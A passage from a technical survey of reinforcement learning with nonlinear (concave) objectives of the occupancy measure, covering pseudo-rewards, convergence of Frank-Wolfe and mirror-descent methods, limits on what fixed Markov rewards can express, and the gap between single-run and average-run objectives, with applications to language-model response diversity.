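where $D$ penalises distance from the current occupancy measure and $\eta$ controls the step size. Popular algorithms such as PPO and TRPO approximately solve this problem for an ordinary reward. For a nonlinear objective, the pseudo-reward replaces the reward and the update stays the same. Milosevic and Scherf make an exception for Q-learning, which relies on the Bellman equation.

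The argument is convincing about the kind of problem but gives little indication of how hard it is to solve. A step that is safe for an ordinary reward may be too long for a sharply curved objective, because the pseudo-reward is accurate only near the current policy. The algorithm also has to estimate the occupancy measure, and its value estimates go out of date whenever the reward changes.

Their experiments don't settle this either, because neither compares linear and nonlinear objectives in a large neural network, which is what the claim is about. One is a 5 × 5 grid world in which two policies should differ from each other while staying close to a given policy, and the other has two states and two actions. In both, a policy gradient that accounts for the curvature of the space of occupancy measures converges better than a plain one.

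### Guarantees with linear function approximation

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues proved guarantees for state spaces too large to list, under strong assumptions about the environment. In their main setting, transition probabilities have the form

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top M\,\psi(s'),$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are known feature vectors and the matrix $M$ is unknown. With 100 features on each side, $M$ has 10,000 entries, however many states there are. The occupancy measure at step $h$ then has a compact form as well:

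$$d_h(s,a)=\pi_h(a\mid s)\;\omega_{h-1}^\top M\,\psi(s),$$

where $\omega_{h-1}$ is the average feature vector at the previous step. To get the pseudo-reward for a state-action pair, the algorithm only has to estimate $M$ and $\omega_{h-1}$. This works because Lin and colleagues require each pseudo-reward to depend on the occupancy of that pair alone, or of a few others.

In each round, their algorithm computes the pseudo-reward at the current policy and estimates the resulting $Q$-values, with a bonus for unfamiliar features to encourage exploration. It then multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the game, the reward-setter plays the best response and the policy player updates gradually, which reverses their roles in Frank-Wolfe. The output is still a mixture of the policies from all rounds.

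A version that collects a new batch of episodes in each round needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes. A second version runs one episode per round and reuses all earlier ones. Since older policies produced most of that data, it predicts the average features under the current policy with a chain of regressions, working backwards from each step to the start, instead of averaging the features it has seen. This lowers the number of episodes to the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to an error from restricting the policy to a simpler class. A third version achieves the same rate when only $\phi$ is known. These rates match those for ordinary rewards with linear function approximation.

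The match is only in the dependence on $\varepsilon$. The bounds also grow with the smoothness constant $L$, as $L^2$ in the versions that reuse data, whereas an ordinary reward has $L=0$. For entropy, the stated rates are for a fixed smoothing constant $\tau$. A worst-case guarantee for true entropy would require a smaller $\tau$, and so a larger $L$, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks or the number of states grows.

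Lin and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with 40-step episodes. One objective asked the agent to divide its final positions among three corners of a four-room building. The best value, −4/3, requires ending in each corner a third of the time, while always going to the same corner gives −2. With 50,000 episodes, the version that reuses data came close to the optimum and did much better than the version with fresh batches did at any of five batch sizes. It also did best at maximising entropy. But they did not retune the settings for each batch size, and they compared only variants of their own method. They also computed the features from the true transition probabilities, which a real agent would not have. They leave general function approximation, which would include neural networks, to future work.

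## The case that reward is not enough: no fixed reward selects the optimum

With an ordinary reward, a stronger solver never gives a worse result, so a developer can write the reward down and let another team use any algorithm that solves the problem. With a pseudo-reward, a stronger solver can give a worse result. One small step on the entropy pseudo-reward makes a policy more varied, but a perfect solver returns a policy that always gives the same answer. The main reason for saying that reward is not enough is that the reward no longer describes the task by itself, since the result also depends on how hard the algorithm optimises it.

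### Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimum

Zahavy and colleagues make this precise in a lemma. There are an MDP and a concave objective $F$ such that, for every fixed reward $r$,

$$\arg\max_{d\in\mathcal{K}}\,\langle r,d\rangle\;\neq\;\arg\max_{d\in\mathcal{K}}F(d).$$

Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy. For a single prompt, the average score can't exceed the highest score, and a policy that always gives a highest-scoring response attains it. In a larger MDP, a policy that takes an action with the highest $Q$-value in each state is optimal. But with two responses, only the even split maximises entropy, and it is not deterministic. The left-hand set therefore contains a deterministic policy that is not in the right-hand set.

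The lemma still allows a fixed reward for which the even split is one optimal policy among others. A constant reward does this, but it makes every policy optimal. The same happens with any fixed reward that makes optimal a policy giving every response some probability. This is because the maximisers of a linear function over a polytope always form a face (a corner, an edge, a flat side or the whole polytope), and the only face that contains an interior point, such as the even split, is the whole polytope. If the best policy instead mixes A and B and never gives C, a fixed reward can rule out C, but it has to score A and B equally, so it can't determine their proportions.

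### Equal pseudo-rewards at the optimum

The pseudo-reward at the optimum is often one of these uninformative rewards. If a policy gives each of $n$ responses with probability $1/n$, then $-\log\pi(y)$ is $\log n$ for all of them. If a policy matches an expert exactly, the pseudo-reward $-2(\pi(y)-q(y))$ is zero everywhere. In general, a differentiable concave $F$ has a maximum at $d^*$ exactly when

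$$\langle\nabla F(d^*),\,d-d^*\rangle\le 0\quad\text{for every } d\in\mathcal{K}.$$

The optimal policy maximizes the expected pseudo-reward at $d^*$. For a single prompt, this means that all the responses it gives with positive probability have the same pseudo-reward. Any other policy that gives the same responses in different proportions therefore also maximizes the expected pseudo-reward.

The best response is also extremely sensitive near the optimum. If a policy answers A 50.1% of the time and B 49.9% of the time, the entropy pseudo-rewards for the two answers differ by only 0.004, which is enough to make a perfect solver answer B every time. The pseudo-reward gives the right direction, but maximising it outright ignores how small the difference is. The game between a policy player and a reward-setter has the same problem, which is why Zahavy and colleagues have the two players play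 repeatedly.

### The optimum as an equilibrium

*Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Geist, Pérolat and colleagues, 2021) describes the optimum as a Nash equilibrium of a mean-field game. Such a game has a very large population of identical agents, and each agent's reward depends on how the whole population is distributed. Here, the reward for a state-action pair is $\partial F/\partial d(s,a)$ at the population's occupancy measure. A policy is a Nash equilibrium if, when the whole population follows it, no single agent can gain by switching to another. This condition is the same inequality as above, so for a concave $F$, the maximisers of $F$ are exactly the Nash equilibria.

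Commuters choosing between two identical roads are in this position. When both roads carry equal traffic, drivers have no reason to prefer either one. If one road becomes slightly busier and every driver responds at once, they all end up on the other road.

The theorem requires concavity. If the goal is to minimise entropy, for example, the even split is the worst possible policy, but it is still an equilibrium because the pseudo-rewards are equal there.

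Game theorists measure the distance from equilibrium by exploitability, the most that one agent can gain by deviating. Here it is the best-response gap of the Frank-Wolfe method, written $\phi(\pi)$. Geist and colleagues show that for a smooth $F$,

$$\phi(\pi)\le\Delta+D\sqrt{2L\Delta},\qquad \Delta=F(d^*)-F(d_\pi),$$

where $D$ is the diameter of $\mathcal{K}$. Because of the square root, exploitability can be far larger than the true shortfall $\Delta$. For entropy with two answers, a 60/40 policy has an exploitability of 0.243 and a shortfall of 0.020. At 51/49 the numbers are 0.020 and 0.0002. A developer who uses the gap to decide when to stop may therefore train for much longer than necessary.

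*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) applies the equivalence to the reverse problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning normally looks for a fixed reward that the behaviour maximises. The paper shows that this approach does not carry over directly to agents with concave objectives, because of the ties between policies. If an agent spreads its time over every available option, the only fixed rewards it exactly maximises may be those for which all policies are equally good, and an observer would then conclude that the agent had no preferences.

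### Which tasks a fixed reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed reward can fail to express a task even when policies are deterministic. The paper considers three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. Under each definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state, action and next state) can express.

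In one of their examples, the agent visits two states with two actions each, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. There are two such policies. If both are optimal, both actions are optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no reward that could express them, and the proportion of such sets was higher when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. So these failures are not limited to contrived cases, although a random set of policies does not much resemble a task anyone would want done.

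A smooth functional can make both acceptable policies in the two-state example optimal. Treat the states as two equally common prompts, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of the first action at each. The concave objective $F=-(p+q-1)^2$ is 0 for both acceptable policies and −1 for the other two deterministic policies. Its pseudo-reward is higher for the first action when $p+q<1$ and for the second when $p+q>1$. But $F$ is also 0 for a policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability at both prompts. Any concave functional that makes both acceptable policies optimal must also make this one optimal, because the maximisers of a concave functional form a convex set.

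*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues' limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the same state space. If the state also recorded the agent's previous action, a fixed reward could penalise repeating it. Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

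Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, prove that when a task trades off several rewards, a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the desired order only if the trade-off is a linear weighting. For example, suppose response A scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on brevity, response B scores the reverse, and the aim is to maximise the lower of the two average scores. Always giving A or always giving B achieves 0, while an even mixture achieves 0.5. But a fixed reward that ranks the first two policies equally must rank the mixture equally with them.

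Their result requires the reward to order all policies correctly, not just to have the right optimum. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that it is easy to make any deterministic policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action. They prefer the stronger requirement because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. For example, under pass@k with two prompts and two attempts at each, a policy that always solves one prompt and never the other scores 0.5, while a policy that solves each prompt half the time scores 0.75. A reward for correctness ranks these policies equally, although it has the right optimum.

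Their theorem about risk is less relevant to distributional objectives. For discount factors of at least 0.5, it rules out any per-step reward that adds up to a nonlinear function of the original total, such as its logarithm. But the average of that function over episodes is still linear in the distribution of episodes, so a fixed score for each complete episode can express it. A language model that receives one score per response doesn't face this limitation.

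Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. Functions of the occupancy measure can express every ordering of policies that Markov rewards can, and more. Even regularised reinforcement learning, which adjusts the reward by a function of the action probabilities such as entropy, can express orderings that Markov rewards can't. They suspect the most expressive options are intractable in general, and argue that none of the 17 is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise.

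This pessimism is reasonable for arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure, which may be discontinuous, but smooth concave functions are much easier to optimize. Skalse and Abate suggest using policy gradients for any differentiable function of several expected rewards. The expressivity results show that a fixed reward can't select the optimum, but they don't rule out a reward that changes during training.

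### Full best responses jump back and forth

Suppose a policy answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The entropy pseudo-rewards are 0.511 for A and 0.916 for B, so the best response is to always answer B. Under that new policy, A never occurs and has the higher pseudo-reward, so the best response is then to always answer A. The solver alternates between these two policies forever.

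| Round | Latest policy: probability of A | Entropy of latest policy | Running average: probability of A | Entropy of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.600 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.533 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.520 | 0.692 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.433 | 0.684 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.693 |

The running average approaches one half, and its entropy approaches the maximum. The individual policies never improve, and after the first round each is worse than the starting policy.

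In this symmetric example, computing the reward at the latest policy gives the same sequence as computing it at the running average, but usually the choice matters. Suppose an expert answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the objective is the negative squared distance to the expert's policy. If the latest policy always answers A, the pseudo-rewards are −0.2 for A and 0.2 for B, so the best response is always B. If it always answers B, they are 1.8 and −1.8, so the best response is always A. The policies alternate and their average approaches 50% A instead of 90%, so averaging them afterwards does not recover the expert's policy. The average does approach 90% A when the reward is computed at the running average during training, as in Frank-Wolfe.

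### When a mixture is good enough

A mixture policy causes few problems for a robot that collects data, because the robot can follow a different policy in each episode. If each user asks a chatbot for one baby name, a mixture of deterministic policies also produces varied names across users. But if one user asks for ten names in separate requests and the same policy handles all of them, the user gets the same name ten times.

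In *Convex Markov Games*, Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025) study games in which each player has a concave objective. Their score for a random choice of policy reflects this problem, because it averages $F$ over the policies that might be drawn instead of evaluating $F$ at the average occupancy measure. An even mixture of "always A" and "always B" therefore has zero entropy. They also consider learning a distribution over policies impractical, since it would require a grid over policy space or function approximation. They prove that their games have equilibria in which every player uses a single policy.

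A mixture can be turned into a single policy. Dividing occupancies gives one with the same occupancy measure, and Geist and colleagues write it as

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_t\alpha_t\,d_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)}{\sum_t\alpha_t\,d_t(s)},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the weight of policy $\pi_t$ and $d_t(s)$ is the share of time that it spends in state $s$. For a language model in the one-step case, the policies share the same prompts, so the formula reduces to a weighted average of response probabilities. Computing this average exactly requires every model in the mixture.

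Distillation avoids that problem. A developer can draw a model at random for each response, collect many responses, and train one new model to predict them. If half the responses are A and half are B, the new model learns to give each answer half the time. If its KL divergence from the mixture is $\kappa$ after training, the two response distributions differ by at most $\sqrt{2\kappa}$ in $L_1$ distance. An objective whose pseudo-rewards never exceed $B$ in absolute value then changes by at most $B\sqrt{2\kappa}$, which is about $0.14B$ for $\kappa=0.01$. Distillation works best when an episode is a single response. In a long MDP, a small early error can take the new policy into states that the mixture seldom visits, where the new policy has had little training.

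### Small steps and the last policy

Most reinforcement learning for language models never computes a full best response. It moves the policy a short way and then draws new samples. An idealised version of this is mirror descent with a KL penalty, which maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\pi_t}]-\tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$ in each round. The solution multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta r_{\pi_t}(y)}$ and rescales. For entropy, this amounts to

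$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta}.$$

With two answers, each update multiplies the log-odds of A by $1-\eta$. Starting from 0.6 with $\eta=0.5$, the probability of A falls to 0.551, 0.525 and 0.513, and the latest policy itself converges to the even split. With $\eta=1$ it reaches the even split in one update. With $\eta=2$ the probability alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 forever, and with larger values the swings grow. The pseudo-reward has the same formula throughout, so whether training converges depends only on the step size.

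Takakura and colleagues prove that the last policy converges for a general class of objectives. Let $F(\pi)=R(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and let $r_\pi$ now be the functional derivative of $R$ alone. Each update solves

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\pi_t}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big\}.$$

They assume that $R$ is concave and smooth relative to the KL divergence, meaning that for some constant $L$,

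$$R(\pi')\ge R(\pi)+\sum_y r_\pi(y)\big(\pi'(y)-\pi(y)\big)-L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi).$$

Entropy meets this condition with equality when $L=1$. It needs no smoothing constant here because the KL divergence curves as sharply as entropy does when a probability approaches zero.

With $\eta=1/L$, exact pseudo-rewards and an exact solution of every update, the theorem is

$$F(\pi^*)-F(\pi_T)\le\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)}{(1+\beta/L)^T-1}.$$

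The proof is short. Write $\Delta_t=F(\pi^*)-F(\pi_t)$ and $K_t=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)$. Apart from a constant, relative smoothness makes the function that each update maximises a lower bound on $F$ that touches it at $\pi_t$, so $F$ never falls. The two KL penalties make this lower bound drop by at least $(L+\beta)K_{t+1}$ between its maximum and $\pi^*$. Because $R$ is concave, the bound's value at $\pi^*$ is at least $F(\pi^*)-LK_t$. Together these facts give

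$$\Delta_{t+1}\le LK_t-(L+\beta)K_{t+1}.$$

Since $\Delta_{t+1}$ is never negative, each update divides the KL divergence from the optimum by at least $1+\beta/L$. Weighting the inequalities by powers of $1+\beta/L$ and summing them gives the theorem.

The convergence is exponential, but it can be slow. If someone will later pick the best of four responses, with rewards between 0 and 1, Takakura and colleagues' analysis gives $L=12$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting divergence of $K_0=1$, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 290 updates. With $\beta=0.0001$, a value they use in one experiment, it takes about 1,200 updates, and the bound behaves almost like $LK_0/T$ over those updates. The gap between the two counts would be larger in practice, because a weaker penalty usually lets the optimum lie further from the starting model.

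A second theorem allows for errors but gives a weaker guarantee. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the run, with later policies more likely to be drawn, and it includes an extra error of $2(\varepsilon+\delta)/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the estimated pseudo-reward, and $\delta$ is the mean squared error of the update. If $\varepsilon+\delta=0.001$, the extra error is 0.02 for $\beta=0.1$ and 2 for $\beta=0.001$. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are worst-case errors over all possible responses, including ones the model almost never produces, and nobody can verify such a bound for a neural network.

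Methods of this kind also exist for MDPs. Geist and colleagues borrow one from mean-field games. It sums the $Q$-values from all rounds, applies the softmax function to the total to get a policy, and returns the last policy. In their experiments, it appeared to converge much faster than fictitious play, which is Frank-Wolfe with equal weights for all past policies. *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* proves an error rate of order $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds for a version whose update has a closed-form solution.

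### What neural networks take away

Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that ordinary gradient ascent on the parameters also reaches the global optimum when the problem has hidden convexity. They assume that parameters and occupancy measures correspond one to one, that the set of each is closed and convex, and that neither changes too abruptly with the other. Under these conditions, the straight line from the current occupancy measure to the optimal one corresponds to a curve in parameter space. Since $F$ is concave, moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap to the optimal value. A gradient step does at least as well, apart from an error proportional to $\alpha^2$.

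This is the same trade-off as in the Frank-Wolfe proof, and it gives a gap proportional to $1/k$ after $k$ steps. The result is a single policy, so there is nothing to mix or distil. If $F$ is also strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the gap shrinks exponentially. Zhang and colleagues observe that a nonlinear objective can therefore be easier to optimise than an ordinary reward, which has no curvature in the occupancy measure.

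Neural networks break more of these assumptions than the one-to-one correspondence. The set of occupancy measures that a network can produce need not be convex, and this alone can create a false optimum. Suppose a model makes two independent yes-or-no choices, each "yes" with probability $t$, and the response is the number of yeses. If the rewards for 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0 and 2, the expected reward is $(1-t)^2+2t^2$. Gradient ascent from any $t$ below 1/3 ends at $t=0$ with a reward of 1, although $t=1$ gives a reward of 2. The correspondence is still one-to-one here, because every $t$ gives a different distribution. But the model can't produce an even mixture of 0 and 2, so it can't follow the straight line from the distribution at $t=0$ to the one at $t=1$.

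The reward in this example is fixed, so the difficulty isn't specific to pseudo-rewards.

### With a KL penalty, a fixed reward does select the optimum

Adding a KL penalty to the objective changes what a fixed reward can do. As before, let $F(\pi)=R(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The optimum then satisfies Passaro and colleagues' fixed-point equation

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r_{\pi^*}(y)/\beta\big).$$

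If we freeze $r_{\pi^*}$ and treat it as an ordinary reward with the same KL penalty, the resulting problem has exactly one solution, the right-hand side of the equation, so that solution is $\pi^*$. This doesn't contradict Zahavy and colleagues' lemma, because the KL penalty is nonlinear and selects among policies that the reward alone would leave tied.

But writing down $r_{\pi^*}$ requires $\pi^*$, so a developer would first have to solve the original problem. With the squared-distance objective, suppose the expert answers A 90% of the time, the reference model answers A and B equally often, and $\beta=0.5$. The optimal policy then answers A 75.8% of the time, and at that policy the pseudo-reward for A is 0.57 higher than for B. A developer who already knew this number could fix the reward at 0.57 for A and 0 for B throughout training and get the right policy.

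Repeatedly computing the current policy's pseudo-reward and fully solving the resulting KL-penalised problem does not converge in this example. Starting from an even split, the probability of A goes to 0.961, 0.381, 0.985 and 0.337, and eventually alternates between about 0.99 and 0.33. With an additional penalty for moving away from the current policy and $\eta=1$, it goes to 0.744, 0.755 and 0.757, approaching 0.758. The KL penalty towards the reference model makes it possible for a fixed reward to select the optimum, and the one towards the current policy lets training find it.

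The fixed reward must be more accurate when $\beta$ is smaller. If every reward is off by at most 0.01, each response's probability changes by a factor of at most 1.22 when $\beta=0.1$, but by a factor of up to 7.4 when $\beta=0.01$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, any error can upset the proportions, and the solver must again choose among tied policies.

### The word "reward" and the choice of algorithm

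Part of the disagreement is only about what counts as a reward. If a reward must be a function of state and action that is fixed before training, the lemma shows that reward is not enough, whatever the algorithm. If a reward may depend on the current policy, every differentiable objective has one, and the claim that reward is enough adds little to the chain rule. Some cases fit either description. For example, the same program with an exploration bonus based on visit counts has a changing reward if the state is only the robot's position, but a fixed reward if the state also includes the counts.

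The rest of the disagreement is about algorithms, not definitions. In the examples above, the same pseudo-reward formula led to the optimum or to an endless cycle, depending on how far the policy moved between reward updates. Software for fine-tuning language models already takes short steps and returns its latest policy, so it suits these objectives better than a solver that runs to completion. But the convergence theorem for the last policy also assumes exact pseudo-rewards, while a training run has to estimate them from a few samples.

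## What changes when only a finite number of samples is drawn

Estimating pseudo-rewards from a few samples can bias the gradient. The number of samples can also affect which objective is appropriate. An engineer who wants a robot to cover a building may care about where it goes on average over many runs, or about how well it covers the building in the one run it will make. When the objective is nonlinear, these goals can have different optimal policies.

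### The average run and the single run

Write $\hat d_n$ for the empirical distribution of $n$ runs, meaning the share of time the agent actually spent in each state. Its expectation is the state distribution $d_\pi$. The objective so far has been $F(d_\pi)$, which applies $F$ after averaging over all possible runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, call this the infinite-trials objective and contrast it with the finite-trials objective $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d_n)]$, which applies $F$ to the runs that happen and averages afterwards. The two are equal when $F$ is linear. For a concave $F$, Jensen's inequality gives

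$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat d_n)\big]\;\le\;F(d_\pi).$$

The gap can be as large as the objective itself. Suppose a robot can choose either of two rooms at each of six steps. Under all three policies below, it spends half its time in each room on average.

| Policy | Entropy of expected distribution | Average entropy of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a room at random and stay there | 0.693 | 0 |
| Pick a room at random at every step | 0.693 | 0.599 |
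| Alternate between the rooms | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Frank-Wolfe can return a mixture like the first policy, even though its output is proven to have near-maximal entropy. Over ten independent runs, the same policy does much better, with an average pooled entropy of 0.640.

The right $n$ is the number of runs whose results someone will use together. Mutti and colleagues argue that the finite-trials objective is the one that matters in practice, since nobody runs a policy infinitely often. That is right for a trading strategy or a robot that gets one attempt, but less convincing for a robot that collects data over thousands of episodes, because the distribution of its data is then very close to the expected distribution.

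Longer runs don't always close the gap. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that whether the gap disappears in endless runs depends on the environment, although Mutti and colleagues had suggested that it fades. The gap disappears for long-run averages if every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, because the averages from one endless run then match the expected ones. It can remain if a run can end up in one of several separate regions, as in the stay-in-one-room policy. It also generally remains under discounting, because the early steps keep their weight however long the run lasts. In the paper's simulations, a little random movement between all states removed the gap for long-run averages but not for discounted ones.

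### The cost of optimising the wrong objective

Mutti and colleagues bound how much a policy that is optimal for $F(d_\pi)$ can lose on the finite-trials objective. Suppose that $F$ changes by at most $L$ times the $L_1$ distance between two distributions. (This $L$ limits the change in $F$ itself, not in its gradient.) With runs of $T$ steps, the loss is at most

$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2|S|\log(4T/\delta)}{n}}$$

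with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is of order $LT\sqrt{|S|/n}$. For three states, six steps, one run, $L=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 138, although such an $F$ can't vary by more than 2.

The factor $T$ is unnecessary. The share of time that one run spends in state $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $d_\pi(s)$, so its variance is at most $d_\pi(s)$, and averaging $n$ runs divides the variance by $n$. Summing the standard deviations over all states gives an expected $L_1$ error of at most $\sqrt{|S|/n}$. For a concave $F$, the loss is therefore at most $L\sqrt{|S|/n}$, or 1.73 in the example. A related bound by Santos and colleagues for discounted runs depends on the run length only logarithmically, apart from a small term for cutting runs short.

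Smooth objectives do better still. If $M$ is the smoothness constant, the first-order errors average out and the loss is at most $M|S|/(2n)$. Santos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap with the same dependence on $n$. Restated for an $F$ that curves downwards by at least $c$ everywhere, it is

$$F(d_\pi)-\mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat d_n)\big]\;\ge\;\frac{c}{2n}\sum_{s,a}\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat d_1(s,a)\big].$$

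The bound holds with equality for the negative squared distance to an expert. If the expert divides its time evenly between two rooms and the learner picks one at random and stays, the gap over $n$ runs is $1/(2n)$, which is 0.5 for one run and 0.005 for a hundred.

### One run as an ordinary problem over histories

The single-run objective has a fixed reward if the state includes the past. Mutti and colleagues build a new MDP whose states are the histories of the old one. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is $F$ of the visit frequencies in that history. The expected total reward is exactly $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d_1)]$, so the Bellman equation holds and some deterministic policy is optimal. In the original MDP, this policy needs memory. For example, a robot in the middle of three rooms should go left if it has already been to the right. Without memory it can only choose at random,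 and some runs will visit the same side twice.

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) proves that, for entropy with finitely many samples, deterministic policies with memory are always sufficient, while policies without memory generally are not. For $F(d_\pi)$, by contrast, memory doesn't help and randomness may be necessary.

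The difficulty is the number of histories, which can reach $(|S||A|)^T$. This is 46,656 with three states, two actions and six steps, and about $10^{44}$ with 43 states, four actions and 20 steps. However, the order of past visits doesn't matter, because $F$ depends only on how often each state occurs. The current state and the visit counts so far are therefore enough to choose an action, and they have at most 252 combinations in the small example. The larger example still has about $10^{16}$ possible sets of final counts.

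The single-trial problem is NP-hard, so no encoding is likely to remove the difficulty altogether. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives a short proof based on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. The agent goes through the numbers one at a time and takes or leaves each, and $F$ is minus the squared difference between its total and the target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 10, the best single run takes 3 and 8 and scores −1. The infinite-trials version is trivial, because taking each number with probability 0.625 gives an expected total of 10 and a score of 0. In actual runs, that policy's average score is about −23.

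Learning an unknown environment adds less difficulty than planning in a known one. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) assumes a planner that solves the single-run problem exactly. With this planner and a known $F$, the total loss over $K$ episodes of learning grows as $T^2|S|\sqrt{|A|K}$, compared with $\sqrt{T|S||A|K}$ for an ordinary reward.

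### Experiments on single runs

Mutti and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of optimal policy on three tiny tasks, with 1,000 runs each. In the exploration task, which had three states and six steps, the policy with memory visited every state twice in every run, reaching the maximum entropy of $\log 3\approx1.099$. The infinite-trials policy acted randomly in all three states, and some of its runs visited them unevenly. In the imitation task, the expert spent 1/3 of its time in one state and 2/3 in another. Over 12 steps, the policy with memory matched these proportions exactly in every run, but the infinite-trials policy often did not.

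The third task was a five-step investment problem with a safe asset, a risky asset and a penalty state. The objective was the average result in the worst 40% of cases. The policy with memory could react to earlier losses and did significantly better. These tasks show that the gap exists, but Mutti and colleagues chose them to be as simple as possible, so we can infer little from them about its usual size.

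In 2025, Santos and colleagues tested larger tasks using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from the current situation and picks the most promising action. This avoids solving for every history. They ran 4,000 search iterations before each step, with a discount factor of 0.9 and up to 200 steps. The table shows the cost of a single run, averaged over ten runs, where lower is better. FrozenLake and Taxi are small grid worlds, and MountainCar's continuous states were reduced to a 10 × 10 grid.

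| Goal | Environment | Random policy | Infinite-trials optimum | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Entropy | Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Entropy | MountainCar | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation | FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation | Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation | MountainCar | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

On the entropy tasks, the infinite-trials optimum was barely better than acting at random. Tree search beat this optimum in every case except imitation in Taxi, where they tied. However, tree search needs a simulator and must store a table of past visits with an entry for every state-action pair.

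### Several runs and independent samples

The history construction extends to several runs if each can take account of the others. Mutti and colleagues (2023) show that $n$ runs in sequence amount to one long run, and that $n$ parallel agents under a central controller amount to one agent with a larger state. But if parallel agents can't communicate, the best shared policy may have to be random, because agents that follow the same deterministic policy in a deterministic environment all do the same thing.

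A language model that answers the same prompt several times is in this last position. Let $g(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ be a fixed score for a set of $n$ responses that doesn't depend on their order. The objective is

$$J_n(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[g(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)\big]=\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_n}g(y_1,\dots,y_n)\,\pi(y_1)\cdots\pi(y_n),$$

which is a polynomial of degree $n$ in the response probabilities. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$ gives $n$ terms, one for each place that $y$ can take in the set. They are equal by symmetry, so the pseudo-reward is

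$$r_\pi(y)=n\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(y,Y_2,\dots,Y_n)\big].$$

In words, it is $n$ times the average score of a set made up of $y$ and $n-1$ fresh samples.

For example, let $g$ be 1 if two responses differ and 0 if they match. If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two sampled responses differ 46% of the time. The pseudo-reward for an answer $y$ is $2(1-\pi(y))$, which is 0.6, 1.6 and 1.8 for the three answers respectively.

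Training doesn't require these probabilities. Substituting the pseudo-reward into the policy gradient gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_n=\mathbb{E}\Big[g(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y_i)\Big].$$

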